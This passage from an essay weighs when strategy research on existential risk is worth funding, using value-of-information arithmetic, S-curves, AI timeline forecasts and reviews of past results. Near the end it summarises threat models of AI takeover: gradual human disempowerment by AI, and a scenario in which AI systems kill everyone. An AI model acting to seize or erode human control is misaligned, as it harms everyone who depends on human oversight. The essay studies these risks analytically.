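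If the stockpile instead cut the risk by 12 units, the study would be worth nothing. Even a campaign that was certain to succeed would achieve only 10, so no answer could change the choice, and the staff would lose 1.2 units by paying for the study. If the stockpile cut the risk by 9 units, perfect knowledge would be worth 0.6 units, but the 80% researcher's prediction would still be worth nothing. Even after she predicted success, the campaign's expected result would be only 7.43 units, so the staff would still buy the stockpile. Research can therefore be a poor use of money even when a perfect answer could change the decision, if nobody can answer the question reliably enough.

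Sign uncertainty usually makes information more valuable. Suppose Open Philanthropy could learn in advance how each of the two grants in Muehlhauser's example would turn out. It would make either grant only in the 40% of cases where it succeeds, and would pay $10,000 per unit of benefit. Without that information, it would pay $25,000 per unit for the grant that could only succeed or do nothing, and $50,000 per unit for the grant that could backfire. This supports Rozendal and colleagues' view of strategic uncertainty, but only to the extent that research can reveal the sign.

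### Which questions are the most informative

A funder with money for a few studies would like to know beforehand which questions it would learn the most from answering. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method for finding such questions. Their test case was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Their measure is also called "value of information", but it concerns beliefs, not decisions. It can be written in the form that Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use. Let *p* be someone's probability for the main question, and *q* the probability that the answer to a smaller question turns out to be yes. The person would move to *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no. The value of the smaller question is then

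$$H(p)-q\,H(p_1)-(1-q)\,H(p_0),\qquad H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

*H* measures uncertainty, and is highest at a probability of 50% and zero when someone is sure. So a question scores well if it is reasonably likely to get an answer that would move the person much closer to certainty. A question about an event that would change everyone's mind but will almost certainly never happen scores low. McCaslin and colleagues report the share of total uncertainty that an answer would remove on average.

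By this measure, the 80% researcher's report would remove about 28% of the staff's uncertainty about the campaign, whatever the stockpile is worth. But the report is worth 2.48 units (before its cost) if the stockpile is worth 3 units, and nothing if the stockpile is worth 12. A study has to give an informative answer to be valuable, but an informative answer is not enough.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, between May 2022 and October 2023. In conversations of about an hour, each person estimated the chance of extinction from AI and then named events that would change the estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely. The interviewers usually asked for such events at three successive dates. A question-writing team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Interviewees could earn $1,000 if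 one of their questions proved among the most valuable.

Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all 75, at about a minute each, which helped the team to narrow them down. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each question that remained, and 11 experts rated random selections. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. These are some of the superforecasters' average scores:

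| Event or subject of the question | Where it came from | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A machine passes a Turing test set up for a well-known bet | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
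| A language model succeeds at chess | Forecasting sites | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions answerable by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

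The comparison somewhat favors the questions from the interviews, since McCaslin and colleagues had mostly picked promising ones from a larger set. The popular questions were chosen only because they had attracted many users, many of whom were probably more interested in the events themselves than in what they implied about extinction. Even so, the study shows that the questions people like to forecast can be nearly useless for answering a larger question they care about.

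The scores also depend heavily on who gives them. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at about 17%. The experts expected that learning whether anyone had built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 would remove nearly 15% of their uncertainty, while the superforecasters expected it to remove only 0.37% of theirs. Each group was also so small that one person's strong opinion could push a question to the top.

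The experts expected later events to be far more informative than earlier ones. On average, the answers to their questions about 2050 and 2070 would remove 5.9% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030. The more informative answers would therefore come too late for anyone who has to make decisions before 2050. The information in the table's top row is also hard to obtain by funding research, because it depends on whether a mass-casualty disaster happens. The method is better suited to choosing warning signs. A funder could decide now what it would do if one of the events happened, and could look for studies that would answer part of the question sooner.

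McCaslin and colleagues relied on people's guesses about how much they would change their minds. Dai and colleagues, some of whom also work at the Forecasting Research Institute, measured actual changes. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had eight language models each propose a smaller question that events would settle within a given 30-day period. Another model worked out when the smaller question was settled. They then compared the market's average price for the original question in the 24 hours before that time and the 24 hours after. If the models had chosen well, the price should have moved.

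More capable models chose better questions (the correlation with general ability was 0.90), but even the best models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that relied on random timing. The weaker models didn't clearly beat it. Newer models may well do better, but the result suggests that picking informative questions is a difficult skill in its own right. The test used questions that Polymarket's users could bet on and see settled, but researchers can't check questions about extinction in 2100 in the same way.

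### Learning by acting

The foundation could also learn whether a campaign would work by starting one. Rozendal and colleagues argued that strategic uncertainty lowers the net value of learning by interacting with the world, because a clumsy attempt can do lasting damage.

Max Daniel replied that they had overstated this, which seemed true to him only of some ways of interacting with the world. People can learn how a government works by studying past cases, taking a job in it or interviewing its staff, without having to recommend anything. His own list of cheap and useful projects included interviews with American officials about how they understood AI. Rozendal agreed and said that they should have written "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting", and that observing a system from the inside can be very valuable and doesn't seem very risky.

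Muehlhauser's advice also supports this. In 2021, he recommended that most people who wanted to do AI strategy research first gain experience in a relevant part of government or at a leading AI company, so that they would know what the people there can and can't do.

The corrected claim is much narrower, and the foundation example illustrates when it holds. Suppose the staff run a pilot campaign in one country that costs a tenth of the budget and predicts as accurately as the 80% researcher. If its direct effects are a tenth of a full campaign's, it cuts the risk by 1 unit when it succeeds and adds 0.8 units when it backfires, for an average reduction of 0.28 units. The foundation can then expect a total reduction of 4.93 + 0.28 = 5.21 units, slightly more than from the study.

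But a backlash may spread to other countries. If a failed pilot turned scientists everywhere against the subject and added the full 8 units of risk, the pilot's average direct effect would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 8 = −2.6. The total would fall to 2.33 units, which is worse than buying the stockpile without learning anything. The pilot is better than the study as long as a failure adds less than 1.5 units of risk.

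A pilot might also be the better guide, because it shows what officials and scientists do, not just what a researcher expects them to do. If it were right 90% of the time, it would be a better choice than the study unless a failure added more than about 3.4 units. So uncertainty is a reason to keep experiments small and easy to stop, but it doesn't always favour research over action. Rozendal and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that AI policy work should concentrate on the near and medium term. People would still learn from such policies, though somewhat less, and would be much less likely to do long-term harm.

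Interviews are cheaper than either option. If interviewing former officials cost 1% of the budget and gave the right answer 65% of the time, the foundation could expect 4.15 units. The interviews would provide more than half of the study's net benefit for a tenth of its price, so it would make sense to start with them and pay for the full study only if they didn't settle the choice.

People learn more from acting when they can see the result clearly. Daniel expected useful work on strategic uncertainty to look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like Newton working out his mechanics. Rozendal answered that such debates raise questions that need research, and that companies can measure their success by profit, while organisations working on existential risk have no such clear measure. The foundation would see fairly soon whether its pilot had angered scientists or persuaded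 a ministry to inspect more laboratories, but it would still need a model to connect those results to a fall in the risk of extinction, which it could not observe.

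## When strategy research pays most

The value of a strategy study depends on the decision it informs and on how much others have already worked out. A researcher who joins a very young field may spend years finding out what the questions are, and one who joins an old field may find that only the hardest questions are left. Rozendal and colleagues built a model of research priorities on this idea.

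### An S-shaped curve for each level

They treat values, strategy and tactics research as separate levels. They expect that as a field matures, the total value of the research at each level will rise slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again.

Two obstacles slow the early phase. The first is confusion about values, the level above strategy. If the foundation's trustees have not decided how much future generations matter, much of their strategy research will serve goals that they later drop, and the remedy is more work on values. The second is that the problems are still vague and tangled together. Work on ethics won't fix this, and progress will be slow until people disentangle them.

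In the middle phase, researchers can tell in advance which questions are irrelevant, so more of their projects produce something useful. Each good result also suggests several new questions, which other people can take up. Rozendal and colleagues expect exponential growth in this phase. The growth ends when people have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that nobody has, or belong at a lower level. By then the lower level is usually past its own slow start, so extra money does more good there. The best use of extra money therefore moves from values to strategy and then to tactics.

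They sum this up in a rule of thumb: "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". They believe that level is now strategy. The wording is slightly unclear, because the highest level that still responds to new information may not be the one that responds most. A new argument in ethics might change the foundation's goal slightly, while a new fact about pathogens could overturn its whole plan. Rozendal and colleagues would presumably choose strategy in that case. They say strategy research makes most sense when a community roughly knows what it wants, is unlikely to change its mind, and doesn't yet know how to get it.

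The rule applies only to extra effort. Moral philosophers who care about existential risk may do more good by staying in moral philosophy than by retraining. Some tactics research is also worth doing early, since a few findings will be useful under almost any plan, and people who already know how to do such research can respond faster once there is a strategy. Some complain that effective altruists research too much and act too little. Rozendal and colleagues use the model to reply that the balance will shift towards action as clarity grows. That reply is fair if someone can tell when the balance should shift.

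The 2019 article gives no formula, but the logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve, can illustrate the model:

$$V(x)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(x-m)}}$$

Here *x* is the effort that people have put in so far and *V* is the total value of the results. *K* is the most that the research could ever be worth, *r* sets how steep the curve is, and *m* is the midpoint, where growth is fastest. The marginal value, meaning the value per unit of a little more effort, is

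$$V'(x)=r\,V(x)\left(1-\frac{V(x)}{K}\right)$$

With the invented values *K* = 100, *r* = 1 and *m* = 5, this gives:

| Effort so far | Total value | Marginal value | Gain from three more units of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 45.3 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The marginal value of strategy research is the same at 2 units of effort as at 8, so a funder who sees that recent research has achieved little can't tell from this alone whether the field is too young or nearly exhausted. The right response is very different in the two cases, because three more units of effort produce ten times as much value starting from 2 as from 8.

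The table also shows a problem with deciding by marginal value. Suppose the funder could get a steady 10 units of value per unit of effort elsewhere. At *x* = 2, one unit of strategy research would bring only 7.2, but two units would bring 22.2 compared with 20 elsewhere, and three would bring 45.3 compared with 30. A funder who decides one unit at a time would spend the money elsewhere and never get through the slow phase. This is awkward for Rozendal and colleagues, who base their rule on marginal effort but want people to enter a young field. A donor with enough money for only one unit should probably contribute only if others are likely to continue the work.

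The formula can also show when to move on to tactics. Suppose tactics research follows the same curve and has reached *x* = 1, where its marginal value is 1.8. If the two levels did not affect each other, strategy would remain the better use of money until it reached *x* = 9. But in the 2019 model, strategic answers make tactics research easier. If those answers moved the midpoint of the tactics curve from 5 to 3, the marginal value of tactics research would rise to 10.5, and the funder should switch when strategy reached *x* = 7. So in this example, the more strategy research helps the levels below it, the sooner the funder should switch.

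### Evidence for the curve

Rozendal and colleagues support the curve only by describing how such growth might happen and by analogy with other systems. They take their general description of S-curves almost word for word from Goldenberg's 2019 post *S curves for trend forecasting*, which is about how technologies spread and improve. Goldenberg was impressed that writers using very different methods kept finding the same shape, but warned that research on innovation and business is "notoriously low quality". The spread of a product such as the refrigerator among households is also not much like the discovery of new crucial considerations by philosophers.

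Studies of scientific fields are closer to the subject. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) reviews several accounts of how research topics develop, which divide the process into four or five stages. New areas generally begin with a group of scientists agreeing on basic principles and building a conceptual framework. This resembles the early phase in the 2019 model.

In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) measured the pattern using about 1.5 million papers from an online archive, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. They calculated each field's yearly share of the papers. In 66 of the 72 fields they analysed, the share followed the same type of rise-and-fall curve, which forms an S when added up over time. But they chose those 72 from the archive's 175 fields, keeping only fields with one clear peak at least three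 years from either end of the data. This excluded fields that were still growing or had revived after a decline.

The number of papers also measures how much work people did, not how valuable it was. Citations are a rough measure of value, and Singh and colleagues found that papers from the second of their five stages, when a field was spreading but had not yet peaked, received the most citations. This is weak support for a model in which the value of extra work first rises and then falls, because a paper published just before many researchers enter a field will collect citations even if it is ordinary.

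A rival model has no slow start. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that in an area with many different problems, the benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources, because people first solve the problems that take the least work and bring the most benefit. Each doubling of resources then adds the same benefit, so going from 10 researchers to 20 achieves as much as going from 100 to 200. He cites Nicholas Rescher, who found in the 1970s that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern.

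Cotton-Barratt expects his law to fail at the very beginning and end of a field. He thinks early returns may be higher than it predicts, while Rozendal and colleagues expect the opposite. He mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors to young fields grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. Four times as many contributors meant only twice as many first-rate ones, so returns were already diminishing.

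This doesn't rule out a slow start for strategy research, because records of scientific fields omit those that never got going and may begin only after somebody has done the disentangling. Still, a funder should not assume that poor results in a young field will be followed by rapid growth. If returns are logarithmic, strategy research is valuable now because few people have done it, and each further researcher will add less than the one before.

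Even if the S-curve is right, early data show how fast value is growing but almost nothing about what will eventually stop the growth. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) showed that forecasts from such curves tend to be poor unless the data already run past the midpoint. If the ceiling in the illustration were 1,000 instead of 100 and the midpoint 7.3 instead of 5, the total value at *x* = 2 would be 5.0 instead of 4.7, a difference too small to detect in something as hard to measure as strategic insight. At *x* = 8, it would be 668 instead of 95.

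Sandberg and colleagues also found that people who fit these curves to early data tend to place the turning point too close to the present. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper predicted that 14.12 million people would catch COVID-19 in total, less than a tenth of the cases by September 2021. So a funder has some reason to be cautious about claims that strategy research has just passed its best years. Max Daniel suspects that researchers have already found nearly all the crucial considerations they can reliably find, which, if correct, would put the field near the top of the curve.

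Sandberg and colleagues mainly advise learning about the process behind the curve. For strategy research, this could mean asking why projects fail. If researchers keep finding that they meant different things by the question, the field is probably young. If they understand each other well but lack data that nobody can collect, it may have reached a late phase. Goldenberg adds that growth can resume when people remove the obstacle, so a late phase need not be final. For example, a way of estimating the risk of unprecedented disasters could reopen questions that researchers had given up on.

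Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a similar ambiguity for a single problem. A person tries approaches without knowing how good each one is or how hard the problem is, so a failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. The best search in the model alternates between trying new approaches and putting more effort into existing ones. A foundation whose first strategy project disappoints could likewise try a different method before concluding that the subject is hopeless.

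### Work with a deadline

The S-curve shows how progress depends on effort but leaves out time, which matters because a strategy is useless if it is ready only after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord examines when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk. He starts from what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making a certain kind of AI safe and then learn that another danger was greater, that AI companies would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. The same years of work would have been worth more later, which is a reason to delay.

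Ord sets four considerations against it. One is course setting, his term for work that corrects a group's direction. This work is worth more the sooner it happens, because every later year of work benefits. Suppose the foundation will spend a million dollars a year for 20 years, and a better plan would double what each million achieves. Finding that plan after one year improves 19 years of spending, and finding it after 15 years improves only five. Most strategy research on existential risk is course setting.

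Lasting improvements in people's skills or an organisation's efficiency also bring benefits for longer if they come early. The same is true of growth, such as recruiting people who will recruit others. Some research also has stages that people must complete one after another, and adding staff at the last minute cannot shorten them. Ord was least sure about this last point.

Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much if done early. These are guesses, and the argument for course setting has a weakness. The gain from choosing a direction early depends on choosing correctly, and strategists in 2014 were nearsighted too, since they could not see what form the dangers would take. Ord also allows for some early work on specific risks, partly because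 people may need it to find out whether a risk is real.

Cotton-Barratt replied that uncertainty about deadlines favours doing more direct work now. If a danger comes late, many people will have had time to work on it. If it comes soon, only the people working today can do anything, and with diminishing returns their efforts count for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared extra safety work for a world in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (*S*) with work for a world in which it arrives 20 to 70 years out (*L*):

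$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

The first ratio compares how likely the two worlds are. The second compares how relevant today's work would be in each, which is Ord's point about nearsightedness. The third compares the total resources that people will have devoted to each problem before they need a solution. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so work for the early world came out about 3.3 times as valuable as work for the later one, even though they thought the early world much less likely. A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, gave 0.66, slightly favouring the later world.

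The inputs varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for each ratio and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt did not trust the exact results and mainly concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. He also saw value in improving the estimates, which is itself a small piece of strategy research, because swapping one person's figures for another's could reverse the answer.

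Rozendal and colleagues accept that time pressure can defeat their argument. The more likely a dangerous event is to come soon, they write, the more likely it is that people should act on their current best guess. In 2019 they were reluctant to assume short deadlines, because they were very uncertain about the dates and because hurried measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often do long-term harm. They also noted that many promising strategies need decades to work, and thought these probably had a high expected value even after allowing for the chance that time runs out.

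Their other exception concerns decisions by other people that are hard to reverse. A government might be about to adopt a premature national policy on AI that would close off better options for years. If nobody can persuade it to wait, it may be right to step in and limit the damage, even if everyone would have been better off had nobody acted early. The foundation could face the same problem with pandemics if a ministry is drafting a law on dangerous experiments and will accept comments for only one more month. An imperfect comment before the deadline would then be more useful than an excellent report next year. Such decisions can arise however far off the catastrophe is.

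### How much time there is

The foundation's earlier figures show how a deadline affects the value of a study. Buying the stockpile at once was worth 3 units, and paying for the 80% researcher first was worth 4.93. Suppose that a funder of AI work faces a choice with the same numbers, and that the funder's money achieves nothing if very advanced AI arrives before the study is finished. If *s* is the chance of that happening, the study pays when

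$$(1-s)\times 4.93>3$$

or when *s* is below about 39%. Whether it is below 39% depends on how long the study takes and on whose forecast the funder believes.

In March 2026, Toby Ord collected several forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Some of the eight-year gap may come from these different definitions. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

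Each forecaster is also very unsure. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that his milestone would fall between 2027 and some time after 2050, and Ord's 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years. Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range rather than a single year.

For the funder, the forecasts agree about short studies and disagree about long ones:

| Study starting in 2026 | Chance that AI comes first, Kokotajlo | Chance that AI comes first, Ord | Does the study pay? |
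|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | About 27% | Below 10% | Yes, on both forecasts |
| Five years | Above 50% | About 20% | Only on Ord's |

The cut-off at the arrival of AI is crude, because a grant may still do some good after AI arrives and may take years to have an effect. But the table suggests that funders who disagree about AI can still agree to pay for quick strategic work. Long worldview investigations, which take up to five years, are harder to justify to someone who shares Kokotajlo's view.

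Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive have shortened a great deal since the 2019 article. According to a graph that Ord reproduces, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. In 2014 Ord cited an expert survey with a median of 2040 and concluded that there were decades to set a course before most of the specific work. In 2026 he estimated that about 12 years were left. His old argument for postponing technical work on AI is therefore much weaker, and the exception that Rozendal and colleagues made for early risks now covers more of the work on AI. These changes have little bearing on nuclear war or pandemics, except where AI makes them more likely.

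Ord still defends slow projects. He had thought it was too late to write another book on existential risk, because a book takes about five years to have an effect, but then reasoned that he gave AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. He also counts foundational research and new research fields among these slow projects. He says nobody should wait to find out when AI will arrive, because that will probably stay uncertain until it happens. In July 2026, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly holds that strategies that are slow to have an effect are most valuable if AI takes longer to arrive.

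### Leaving the work until later

80,000 Hours' 2026 review of macrostrategy sets out the argument that if AI systems will soon be good at research, perhaps people should leave the hardest strategic questions to them. Later researchers will know more about how AI is developing and may have sophisticated tools to help them reason. Some known threats, such as cyberattacks that use AI, already seem to be materialising, and it may be better to focus on surviving those before studying new questions.

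*Which questions can't we punt*, a post from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends the argument to the case where AI gives humanity far more capacity for strategy work. An extra researcher today may then be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless the results matter before AI provides that capacity or help people use AI better. The post recommends concentrating on decisions that people can't postpone, especially those early in the transition. It also argues that the strategy for this period is still unsettled, contrary to the common view that only implementation remains.

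A commenter on the post worked out how much less research to do on the questions that AI might later answer. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that two questions are equally important, but that there is a 50% chance that AI will make today's work on one of them redundant. The marginal value of work on a question is then proportional to

$$\frac{1-q}{x}$$

where *q* is the chance of redundancy and *x* is the work so far. To make the two marginal values equal, people should do half as much work on the question that AI might answer. At a 90% chance of redundancy they should do a tenth as much. The commenter concluded that the prospect of AI help should influence what people work on but shouldn't exclude any topic.

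The conclusion depends on the logarithmic model. On the illustrative S-curve, five units of effort produce 50 units of value, while half as much effort produces only 7.6. If strategy research yields little at first, it would be better to study a few questions properly than to give many questions half the attention they need.

It is also uncertain when AI will be good enough. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a 2026 article in the journal *Strategy Science*, cites early evidence that language models can write and assess business strategies about as well as experienced professionals, especially for start-ups. Existential risk is a harder test because feedback is much poorer. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted in March that AI would quickly take over the technical execution of alignment research but would not, for at least 18 months, replace human judgement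 about which directions matter. He expects people who choose directions well to become more valuable as execution gets easier. If he is right, progress in AI could raise the value of human strategy research for a while before lowering it.

In response to the argument for waiting, 80,000 Hours argues that nobody knows which risks will prove most urgent or how long the opportunity to act on each will last. A speculative risk may arrive suddenly, and macrostrategy is partly meant to find out what is urgent. 80,000 Hours also considers it unwise to count on easy automation soon, because AI progress is so uneven. It recommends a portfolio in which some people look ahead while others deal with known threats.

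This is a good reply to anyone who would stop strategy research altogether, but it is less persuasive about particular questions, some of which can clearly wait. For example, 80,000 Hours lists the question of how to govern resources once civilisation expands into space. That will probably be easier to study later, though it would be urgent if governments were about to sign a treaty on it. A decision about whether to campaign for a laboratory law can't wait for better tools if a parliament will vote on the law next year. People also need some independent way to judge AI's strategic advice before they rely on it, so they can't wait for AI to tell them how far to trust that advice.

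## What strategy research has found, and whether more can be found

In a comment on the 2019 article, Max Daniel doubted that a little more strategy research would be valuable. The Future of Humanity Institute and others had already put a lot of work into strategy, so if a little more were valuable, he would have expected to be able to name more useful results from the previous five years. He believed there were plenty of crucial considerations left, but doubted that people could find them from their desks. The remaining questions seemed to him either intractable or answerable only by someone who knew a particular context well, such as the inside of an organisation. He told Kristoffersson that Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable results within a few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but added that foundational research may need time.

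Seven years later, we can check Daniel's claim. To count against it, a result should be new, come from strategy research, and change what a reasonable person who accepted it would do. Whether anyone acted on the result doesn't matter here, since people sometimes ignore good research and act on bad research.

### Results from before 2015

Daniel readily accepted some older results. One is that people now create far more extinction risk than nature does. Part of the argument is simple arithmetic. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a constant chance *r* of wiping out the species in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be

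$$(1-r)^{2000}$$

For *r* = 1%, that is about two in a billion, and for *r* = 0.1%, it is about 14%. So the natural risk is very probably well below 1% per century. The record makes the risk look slightly lower than it is, because nobody would be here to observe it if the species had died out. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are far too recent to have a record that limits their risk in this way, so estimates rely on judgement. But those risks could be low and still exceed the natural risk.

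This gives the foundation a reason to spend more on engineered pandemics than on supervolcanoes. Physicists had warned about nuclear war since the 1940s, so only the comparison was new, but the result passes the test. The unilateralist's curse passes too, since someone who learns of it has a reason to consult others before taking a risky step alone. However, Daniel considered it a borderline case, and economists already knew of a related idea, the winner's curse in auctions.

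The EA Forum page on macrostrategy also credits the field with conceptual tools, including existential risk, crucial considerations and differential progress. Differential progress is the idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Another source of successes is the Future of Humanity Institute's 2024 retrospective, to which 80,000 Hours refers its readers. But Sandberg, who wrote it, was a long-standing member of the institute, so it is an insider's account. Calculating a success rate would also require a similar list of the projects that led nowhere.

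### Looking for newer insights

In August 2020, Daniel asked other researchers in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy* for major insights discovered since 2015. Tobias Baumann answered that there had been none, though he thought many smaller insights and refinements added up to significant progress. Daniel broadly agreed. He saw more interest in saving money to give later, less focus on a short list of causes, and concern about more kinds of AI risk, but he was unsure how much of this was due to research.

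The discussion about saving money shows how hard it is to decide what is new. Philip Trammell had argued that philanthropists can profit from being patient. Most people prefer to have things sooner simply because it is sooner, and this impatience raises interest rates. Someone who cares equally about people at all times can collect the extra interest. If impatience adds one percentage point a year, a fund will be about 2.7 times as large after a century as it would otherwise have been. That is a reason to wait, unless the best opportunities to give disappear in the meantime.

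Other participants replied that Robin Hanson had written in 2011 about investing to give later, that Benjamin Franklin had arguably put the idea into practice in 1790, and that Paul Christiano had made the point about impatience at a weekend event in about 2014. One participant asked the others to publish any other old insights they had, so that people wouldn't have to rediscover them.

Daniel came to think his standard might be unreasonable, because research in any field mostly advances through small refinements and nearly every idea has an earlier version. He still thought the shortage of new insights counted somewhat against the field. A commenter suggested that researchers in this field may simply have had less training than academics elsewhere. If so, the field itself might not be unusually hard, and the remedy would be better training.

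So it seems fair to count an old worry as a new result when someone first works it out in enough detail to affect a decision.

### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves slowly and no AI system plots against anyone. Most other accounts of an AI catastrophe involve AI systems seizing power suddenly.

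Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot function for long without meeting people's needs. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

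In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what households want because households have money, which comes mainly from work. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would disappear, and companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also use their profits to oppose any policy that protected human workers, so people who lost economic influence would lose political influence too.

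In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

The weakest claim is probably that human influence depends so much on human labour. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments look after them because they vote. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and still answers to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both cases involve states that still need workers, officials and soldiers, and that nobody knows what a state that needed none of them would do. That is a good reply, but it also means there is little direct evidence for their own prediction.

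*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could instead cause enough political upheaval to stop that progress.

Others had made parts of this argument earlier. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, for example, wrote about technology that replaces workers in 2018. But Kulveit and colleagues connected the economic, political and cultural parts. Because of their conclusion, a funder who thought the problem would be solved once every AI system did what its developer intended now has a reason to pay for other work, such as measuring how much influence people still have. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 attempt to chart how AI catastrophes could unfold, used the scenario as one of its pathways.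 It places much of the remedy outside the laboratories that train the models, in how society integrates AI and supports people who lose their income.

So the result passes, but it is more useful for deciding what to study than for deciding what to do. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Faster change and better futures

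80,000 Hours also recommends two pieces of work from Forethought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should prepare now for many neglected challenges from AI besides misalignment, because AI systems that do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while political institutions would speed up much less. If a treaty took five years to negotiate, technology would advance by the equivalent of 50 years in that time. Governments would face new weapons, claims about the rights of digital minds and disputes over resources in space at almost the same time.

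The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s. A newer claim is that well-behaved AI would leave unsolved many of the problems such an explosion would raise, and that people must prepare for some of them beforehand. A funder who accepts this claim should spend some money on work other than alignment, but only if they think such rapid progress is reasonably likely.

The *Better Futures* series could have a larger effect. It asks what a really good future would look like and how people could make one more likely. Let *S* be the chance that humanity survives, and *F* the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best that people could achieve. The expected value is then

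$$V=S\times F$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that *S* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.2, so *V* is 0.18. Eliminating all extinction risk would bring *V* to only 0.20, while raising *F* to 0.3 would increase it to 0.27. On these numbers, people who want to benefit the long-term future have been working on the smaller problem, extinction risk.

If *F* were 0.9 instead, the two problems would be equally large. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether a pleasant but ordinary future would be nearly as good as the best one or fall far short, which is mostly a question for ethics. It is also unclear whether anyone alive today can change *F* in a way that lasts. The conflict with existential risk reduction is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom's definition already covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Preventing a permanently mediocre future could therefore count as reducing existential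 risk. The series gives people a reason to shift their attention, though that reason comes partly from values research.

Convergence, the group Daniel had challenged, does less well by this test. Its four-part framework, Aird's map of questions and Katzke's case for scenario planning may all help people plan, but none of them contains a discovery that would overturn a plan. The map doesn't answer its questions, and scenario planning is a method borrowed from elsewhere.

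### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made claims that people could check within months. In its scenario, AI coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better agents. This loop takes AI from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI systems kill everyone by the mid-2030s.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he forecast the next five years and got most of them right, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of his co-authors wrote. One of his errors was to expect the United States to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024, when it did so in late 2022.

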